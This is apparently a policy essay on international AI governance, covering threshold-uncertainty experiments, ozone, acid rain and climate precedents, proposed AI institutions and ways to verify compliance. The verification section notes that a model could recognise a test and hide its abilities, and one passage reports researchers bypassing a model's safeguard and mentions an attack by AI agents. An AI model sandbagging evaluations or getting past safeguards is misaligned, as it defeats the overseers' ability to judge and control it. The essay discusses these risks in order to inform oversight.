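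Scientists usually narrow their uncertainty over time, but the players in these single-round games never saw that happen. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds. At first the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, but this did not rescue cooperation. A narrower range of $108 to $132 helped, though not reliably. One possible reason is that the groups had already played five rounds under great uncertainty.

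#### What the game implies for AI

The experiments suggest that governments would gain more from knowing where the danger begins than from another estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be, which is what arguments about AI are often about. Capability thresholds are therefore the more useful thing to study, but a threshold such as "meaningful uplift" for someone building a weapon is the sort of wide range that failed in the Magdeburg experiments.

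Under the formula, however, a larger loss makes a wider range tolerable. At a loss of €95, even the range from 100 to 200 would be narrow enough. If governments were first convinced that AI could kill most of their people, they might therefore cooperate without knowing exactly where the danger begins.

The students were also equals who knew the rules and believed in the wheel, whereas governments are unequal and some doubt that there is any danger point. The pool of chips is also a poor model of AI because one developer could cross a dangerous line alone, however careful the others are. Restraint would be easier if everyone knew where the line was, since nobody wants to cause a disaster that also hits them. If developers disagree about where it is, the most optimistic one decides for everyone how far to go.

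### Ozone: a treaty before proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans because the chemicals were cheap and seemed harmless. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and the richer ones agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

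Nobody had yet established what caused the Antarctic hole. Research aircraft were flying into it that same month, and an international panel announced only in March 1988 that CFCs were responsible. The negotiators had a credible theory, models that predicted gradual damage, and a large international assessment that had brought these together in 1986. The treaty shows that governments need not wait for conclusive evidence.

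The expert panels mattered even more after the signing, because governments now had a duty to consider new findings and the power to act on them. The Protocol requires governments to review their limits at least every four years using reports from panels on science, environmental effects and technology. The first reports came out in 1989. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without further ratification.

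Science was only one reason for success. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. American officials calculated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, mainly because fewer people would get skin cancer. In the two-state example, a country in that position has an *h* larger than *L*, so it has no dilemma.

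The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett and Dannenberg credit this clause with enforcing the treaty. A country wants to join if it expects others to join and would lose more from the trade restrictions than it would gain by free-riding. Money also helped. China and India joined after richer countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for developing countries.

These causes are hard to separate fully because the science helped produce the substitutes. Without it, DuPont would have had no reason to replace a profitable product that worked well. The assessments seem to have created the demand for a treaty and kept improving it, while low costs and the trade clause made it safe for countries to comply.

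### Acid rain: counting who pollutes whom

Sulphur from power stations in one European country could fall as acid rain on lakes and forests in another. Scandinavian governments complained about this for years, and the countries responsible doubted the evidence. In 1979 governments from both sides of the Cold War signed a convention on the problem, but it set no limits on emissions. Its most useful part was a joint monitoring programme, which measured the pollution and calculated how much of it each country sent to its neighbours.

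The first sulphur protocol, signed in 1985, required a 30% cut by 1993. Britain refused to join, and several countries that did were already heading for such a cut for reasons of their own. West Germany had changed sides in 1982 after reports that its own forests were dying. This looks like Haas's mechanism at work, since Germany's leaders revised their interests when they learned of harm at home. (The forecasts of mass forest death later proved much too gloomy, so the experts who change a policy are not always right.)

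For a second protocol in 1994, scientists estimated how much acid different soils and lakes could absorb without lasting damage. Negotiators used these "critical loads" and a computer model of costs to give each country its own target. The critical loads were a kind of danger point, but governments used them mainly to decide how much each country should do.

European sulphur emissions fell by more than half between 1980 and 2000. British power companies were switching from coal to gas at the time, heavy industry in eastern Europe collapsed after 1989, and EU law separately required cuts. The assessments clearly shaped the 1994 targets, but nobody can say with confidence how much of the fall they caused.

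The monitoring programme may be the better precedent for AI. It allowed governments that were hostile to each other to contribute to the same measurements before they had agreed on any serious limit. The Network of testing institutes does something similar among friendly governments, but China is not a member.

### Climate: good reports and rising emissions

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) points out that the IPCC has produced six full assessments in 37 years, each closely tied to high-level climate policy. The IPCC's first report appeared in 1990, two years before governments agreed on the UN climate convention. Even so, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about 60% higher than in 1990.

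Ozone and climate both had respected scientific assessments, so the quality of the science cannot explain why the results were so different. A few companies made CFCs, and substitutes were within reach, whereas almost the whole world economy ran on fossil fuels. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own contribution and faces no penalty for missing it.

Governments also never had a definite danger point. In 2009 they adopted a limit of 2°C, which they attributed to "the scientific view". Hurlstone and colleagues reply that scientists agree that dangerous thresholds exist, but not on where they are. One estimate is that the great ice sheets would melt at a carbon dioxide concentration between 350 and 550 parts per million. Within a year of choosing 2°C, governments were discussing 1.5°C. They behaved much like the students who faced an uncertain threshold, setting a goal that was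 probably too weak and making pledges that would not meet even that goal.

Nobody can observe a world without the reports, so we can't conclude that they achieved nothing. The price of solar power fell by more than four-fifths in the 2010s, after governments in Germany, China and elsewhere spent heavily to support it. Concern about the climate was one of their reasons, along with industrial policy and energy security. Here too, the science may have worked partly by helping to create a cheap substitute, though it took decades.

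### What is different about AI

Companies hold much of the evidence about AI risks. Chemical manufacturers also knew things about CFCs that outsiders did not, but any country with the right instruments could measure the ozone layer. A government that wants to know what an unreleased AI model can do has to ask its developer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a record of discussions at a specialist workshop, warns that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to understate the risks of their own systems.

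Findings about AI also go out of date faster than findings about the atmosphere. CFCs behave the same way today as they did in 1987, so a report every four years was enough. A new AI model may have abilities that no earlier one had, and better tools can make an old model more dangerous after its release. In terms of the game, scientists might narrow the range, only for it to widen again.

AI has no agreed unit of risk either. Ozone negotiators could count tonnes of each chemical and weight them by the damage they do, and acid rain negotiators counted tonnes of sulphur. The EU and California use the amount of computation used to train a model to decide which developers their rules cover. Computation is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, because better methods let a smaller model match a larger one.

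Incident counts are not much better. According to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), recorded AI risk incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. That total combines privacy violations with security failures, and some of the rise must come from the growing use of AI and greater attention to its failures. A government's promise to halve the total would therefore have no clear meaning.

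Experts are also divided about the worst outcomes. Some AI researchers think a catastrophic loss of control is likely without new safeguards, and others think the idea is confused. A careful assessment has to report both opinions, so a government can quote whichever it likes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites one scholar who contrasts today's lack of international consensus on AI risks with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. In 1987, ozone scientists disagreed about the cause of the hole and the speed and size of the damage, but far less about the basic chemistry.

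These differences are smaller for some dangers than for others. An institute can test whether a model finds flaws in software, compare the result with a human expert's, and repeat the test on the next model. It has no comparable test for when people would lose control of a self-improving AI. Shared science is therefore more likely to support a rule on cyberattacks than one on self-improvement, although many people calling for rules worry more about self-improvement.

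Unlike CFCs, frontier AI also has no obvious substitute. The closest equivalent is an inexpensive safeguard that removes little of what customers want, and assessments could help governments find such safeguards.

### Where governments have used the AI reports

Few official decisions clearly draw on the reports. The Singapore Consensus and Tsinghua University's list of topics for US-China talks both drew on the Safety Report, but both are proposals by experts.

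The best example of the Safety Report influencing law is indirect. In June 2025 a group of academics advising California's governor drew on the Safety Report's account of the risks in a report of their own. Legislators cited the group's work that year in SB 53, the state's law on safety frameworks. In Europe, Bengio chaired one of the working groups on the EU's code of practice while leading the Safety Report. Any ideas the two texts share may have reached the code through him rather than through the Safety Report.

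Governments have failed to mention the reports on more prominent occasions. In February 2026, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced that the new edition would inform discussions at the New Delhi summit. It may have done so, but the declaration that governments then endorsed does not name the report or contain the word "safety".

In November, the signatories of the 2026 Paris Declaration said they were building on work that included the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the G7 meeting in Evian, the Security Council's meeting on AI and the Call for Control. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands credits researchers in general terms but does not name the Safety Report or the UN Panel, although Bengio took part in the meeting.

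The Safety Report may have influenced the Paris text without being named in it, but the overlap between them is weak evidence that it did. The Paris signatories were worried about cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control, all of which the report covers. But governments had already named hacking, biotechnology and problems of control at Bletchley Park, before Bengio's group had written anything.

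The UN Panel has had less time. Governments heard its findings at the Global Dialogue in July because the General Assembly's resolution put the findings on the programme. As far as the public record shows, no government has yet changed a law or a negotiating position because of them.

Events have had a more visible effect than the reports. The US government asked OpenAI to limit a release because it was worried about what that particular model could do, and the promises made in Paris on incident reporting followed a summer of real incidents. The reports can still be useful. Governments also responded faster to the Antarctic ozone hole and Germany's sick forests than they had to any assessment, and they then needed scientists to explain what had happened and what would prevent more of it.

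### Defenders and sceptics

Defenders of the assessments can ask for patience, because thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and the first full Safety Report is less than two years old. An existing panel also helps when a shock comes, because governments need an explanation from people they already know and have no time to appoint a new panel. The UN Panel's quick brief on the Hugging Face attack is a good example.

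The World Internet Conference's report shows that demand for coordinated rules also comes from outside the West. A researcher from Beijing and one from the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. They drew on the experience of other fields to argue for a framework centred on the UN.

Sceptics reply that thirteen years may be too long for AI, and that ignorance was never the main obstacle, because a state that gains by racing will still gain however good the scientific reports are. They can also point to weaknesses in the IPCC's record. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* noted that the IPCC's need for consensus exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates, and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of the models.

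That last criticism applies less to the AI reports, because no government can veto a sentence in them. But the workshop's participants saw no easy way to protect an assessment from pressure without losing the legitimacy that broad participation brings, and they considered this at least as much a political problem as a technical one.

The Magdeburg experiments suggest that a scientific panel's honesty could discourage cooperation. The panel would have to tell governments that the danger point could be almost anywhere, and groups in the experiments who heard something similar stopped cooperating. Scientists should not respond by inventing a precise figure. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, so the warning is still worth giving.

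It would be better for governments to create a threshold themselves. They could agree that a model with a certain score on a certain test needs certain safeguards, and that a country that ignores the rule loses something valuable, such as access to the others' markets. Countries would then know exactly when that loss begins, even if they don't know when AI becomes catastrophic. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of deliberate enforcement when the natural consequences are too uncertain to deter anyone.

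Technical standards can sometimes get countries to cooperate without the threat of punishment. The treaty on pollution from ships succeeded by setting standards for oil tankers that became more worthwhile for each country to adopt as others did. A common safety test for AI could work the same way if a system that passed it once could be sold in many countries.

Under either approach, scientists would choose the test, keep it up to date and report who had failed it, which is a narrower task than predicting catastrophe. The Montreal Protocol shows how such reports can be connected to decisions. It requires governments to reconsider their limits on fixed dates and allows a large majority of them to tighten the limits. Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel is tied to a treaty of this kind.

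## Proposals for an international institution, and the meetings ahead

In the Call for Control, issued in September 2026 and published by the President of the Republic of Finland, 22 leaders ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. They do not suggest who would belong to it or what its members would do once they had convened.

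### If a model crossed a threshold

A hypothetical example shows how much of this already exists. Suppose governments have agreed to respond jointly to any AI model that can break into a well-defended network without human help in at least half of its attempts. In January 2027, an American company tests an unreleased model, which succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts.

| Step | Who could act | Working mechanism in December 2026? |
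|---|---|---|
| Detect the ability | The company; government testers, if it lets them in | Partly |
| Warn other governments | The US government | Informal contacts; the channel with China was not yet working in mid-November |
| Check the result | Another country's testing institute | Only with the company's consent |
| Convene states | The Security Council, or the host of the next summit | No body has this task |
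| Respond | The US government; the EU within its own market | National and EU powers only |

Even the test result could be disputed. Because of chance, a score of 60% on 100 attempts means that the model's true success rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If the company had made only 25 attempts, the range would be about 41% to 79%, and the company could reasonably deny that its model had crossed the line. The institution's standard would therefore have to specify the number of attempts as well as the score.

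The company would then decide whom to tell. American officials test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, with little funding. CAISI's successor, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a high test score alone does not count as an incident.

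The last step has a precedent. In June 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, days after their launch. TechCentral reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker rival models could do the same, but it had to switch off both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had followed no rules or protocol. One government can act very quickly, but customers in every other country also lost access, and their governments had no part in the decision.

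### Bodies to copy

Most proposals borrow from organisations that already deal with something dangerous.

| Model | What it does | What makes others comply | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspects nuclear sites and accounts for nuclear material | It can report a state to the Security Council | Copying a model is far easier than making bomb fuel |
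| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets safety standards and audits national regulators | Countries can restrict airlines from states with poor oversight | Few countries have a regulator able to judge frontier models |
| Financial Action Task Force and Basel Committee | Write standards on money laundering and bank safety, without a treaty | Banks and investors are wary of countries that fall short | A small group writes rules for everyone |
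| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Polices American brokers under government supervision | It can fine firms or expel them from the business | The firms it polices pay for it |

The IAEA is the most ambitious model. Its inspectors mainly compare a country's declared nuclear material with what they find, and they use seals and cameras to detect removals between visits. This works because a bomb needs a physical material that is hard to make. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip.

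ICAO asks less of states, because it checks whether a country supervises its own airlines properly and leaves inspecting the airlines to that country. A similar AI body would audit the American or Chinese regulator without entering the developers' offices, which both governments might find easier to accept. But each country would first need a regulator with real powers over frontier models.

### What the company leaders propose

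Altman told the New Delhi summit in February that the world might need "something like an IAEA" that could respond quickly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In June he and other executives discussed a forum for global standards with leaders at the G7 summit in Evian, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He returned to the idea two weeks later in the *Financial Times*. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as proposing a "US-led international forum" that would analyse risks, make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules, and withdraw access from those that break them.

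On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published the most detailed plan for such a body, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA and funded mostly by the industry. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier. At first, developers would voluntarily submit those models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

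The tests would change about every three months. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, would also oversee the new body. The Commission is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to organisations of this type.

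In June, Amodei had proposed something stronger in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, based on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Independent testers would check every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release. He also wanted a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries, so that staying outside would become steadily less attractive.

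Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that all three men wanted outside testing and American leadership but differed mainly on whether the government alone should have the final say. The summer plans all called for review before release, which does not cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

On 30 November, Amodei and Altman proposed limits on development itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The assessments would come before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before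 using a powerful new model to build the next one. A 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six, however quickly AI learned to build its successor, but the rule would not limit how much more capable each generation could be.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) says developers would have to show their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. Britain's AI Security Institute has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, The Straits Times reports. If the institute is right, a strict version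 of OpenAI's rule would in effect pause the development of more powerful systems.

OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is √(1/16), or 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A lower score means better prediction, but the score also depends on the text and on how the software divides it into pieces. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published, because the figures come from its internal code.

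So far the companies have made only voluntary commitments. On 29 September the heads of six companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The accord relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summed up the position on 2 December as "no new laws, no real enforcement". Democrats will control Congress from January and may try to change that, but Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

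#### The red-lines call

A year earlier, people outside the companies had asked governments for firmer limits. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN Panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. In it, more than 200 public figures, including Bengio and Hinton, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do and what people must never use them for, and to enforce that agreement.

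A red line is stricter than the kind of threshold that signatories of the Call for Control describe, because it requires a developer to stop, whereas the threshold would prompt states to meet. As of 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, no declaration that governments had signed jointly contained a red line.

### What outsiders could check

Either kind of rule needs verification, and it is much easier to verify how much computing power a site has than how the site uses it. Inspectors could estimate quite well the most computation that a known site could put into training. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the 10²⁶ threshold that California uses to identify frontier developers. The largest sites need so much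 electricity and cooling that satellites can help to find them. However, inspectors could not tell from a site's electricity use whether its chips were training a model or serving customers, and a developer could split the training between sites.

Checking where a chip is may also be feasible. A trusted computer sends the chip a challenge that only this chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key. It also cannot locate chips that smugglers have kept off the register. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported American chips to have some means of location checking. Amodei urged Congress to pass it and two other bills on chip controls, according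 to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

Test results are harder to verify. An inspector can run a test again and take a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. If the inspector trusted the equipment reporting the code, comparing fingerprints later would show whether the company was running the model it had submitted. But a model could recognise the test and hide its abilities, and its fingerprint would still match.

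Evaluators embedded in an AI company might notice what a formal test misses. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give them access like an employee's. The blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has fully done so, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. If companies don't show everything to outsiders they invited, they will show less to inspectors from a rival state.

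Incidents are the hardest to predict. Victims may notice an attack on their own systems, as Hugging Face did, without knowing whose agents are responsible. If a model misbehaves only inside a laboratory, outsiders depend on the company, an evaluator or a whistleblower to report it.

Each method has gaps, so researchers suggest combining them. Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches. These include security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and whistleblower programmes. Engineers had not yet built or stress-tested much of the equipment.

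Combining methods would also make smaller penalties effective. In the two-state example, the penalty had to exceed 2 if outsiders caught a cheat half the time. With three independent methods that each catch a cheat half the time, a cheat escapes one time in eight, and a penalty of about 1.15 is enough. States could start with incident reports and declared data centres, then add intrusive checks as the equipment improves. They should not promise limits on self-improving AI in the belief that anyone can already verify those limits.

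### The treaty that already exists

States can already sign one international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day. Canada and Japan followed in 2025.

States that join must make sure AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. The rules apply directly to public bodies and companies working on their behalf. For other companies, a state may apply the same rules or choose different measures with the same aim. People affected by an AI system should be able to learn enough about its use to challenge a decision.

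The convention's exemptions cover much of what worries governments about frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also generally excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. It contains no capability thresholds or inspections. Parties report to one another on what they have done.

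The convention binds only the signatories that ratify it. It takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. Ratification has been much slower than signature. The negotiators showed that the United States and Europe could agree on a treaty text in about two years, but they did so partly by leaving out defence and giving each state wide discretion over private companies.

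### Objections and replies

Trump objects that the United States does not need an international institution. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Supporters can reply that joining a treaty is a sovereign decision, and that a body like ICAO would leave American companies under American law. This reply is persuasive for setting standards but weaker for verification, because a data centre may do both military and commercial work, and neither the United States nor China will readily let the other's experts inside.

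Other countries have the opposite problem with Hassabis's plan, which would leave the decisive power in the United States. TechCentral points out that no African government would have a voice in the body that decides which models reach its own market. The plan also does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to AI, and the company published its latest model for anyone to download, so no regulator can recall it.

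An institution under the UN could give poorer countries a vote. Brookings notes that all 193 member states could already take part in the Global Dialogue in July. But a vote would not be enough for a country without people who can test AI systems. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced Burnham's offer to open the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. This would help more in the short term, but it would leave those countries dependent on Britain's goodwill.

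Another complaint is that the companies want rules that suit them. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of its own regulation. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits but firms making many small custom models cannot. Hassabis's plan would exempt models below the frontier, which answers most of that objection. The exemption becomes riskier as smaller models catch up, since people can download many of them and remove their safeguards.

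The largest companies could still capture the standards body even if start-ups are exempt, because they would pay for it and help to write its first tests. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, warns that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems and give governments political cover, TechCentral reports. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer on condition that government and civil society join the work and the results are enforceable. Wheeler notes that the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee succeeded because countries that ignored their standards faced real consequences. A compulsory government levy on developers would be safer than contributions that a company could threaten to withdraw.

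Treaties are also slow. By the time enough states had ratified one, its threshold might be several model generations out of date. Aviation partly avoids this problem because ICAO's council can adopt new technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states object. An AI treaty could likewise set the duties and leave the tests to a technical committee. Governments could also begin with matching national laws. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's chief of global affairs, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a global framework led by the United States. That route is quicker, but it includes China only if China chooses to adopt matching laws.

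The most realistic starting point is a small technical body that maintains common tests and receives incident reports, with a rule that certain reports automatically trigger a meeting. It would fill the fourth row of the table above and could begin before inspectors have a reliable way to look inside a data centre, though it would not stop a determined government from racing.

### The meetings ahead

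Governments have several dates on which they could take this up.

| Date | Meeting | Relevant business |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit near Miami | The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards beforehand |
| May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Governments seek "common understandings" |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | Prosperity through AI; its trustworthy, responsible and safe use |
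| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 leaders' summit, Manchester | Britain's proposed Manchester Compact |
| 2027–28 | UN General Assembly session | Review of the Global Digital Compact |
| 2028 | AI summit in the United Arab Emirates | Not yet announced |

The UN Panel has to present a report at the Global Dialogue each year, so May is the natural deadline for the full version of its preliminary report. The Geneva summit comes about a month later, so ministers could arrive with new findings and a record of where governments agree.

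Switzerland will hold its summit at the Palexpo centre, back to back with AI for Good, according to NDTV (2026). The Swiss minister Albert Rosti said that his government wants stable and effective processes for international dialogue. The summits have lacked such processes because each host has chosen its own subjects and been free to drop those of the previous host. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Switzerland also plans to work with the United Arab Emirates, the host in 2028. The Emirates signed the Call for Control, so the two hosts could put the institution proposed in the Call on both agendas.
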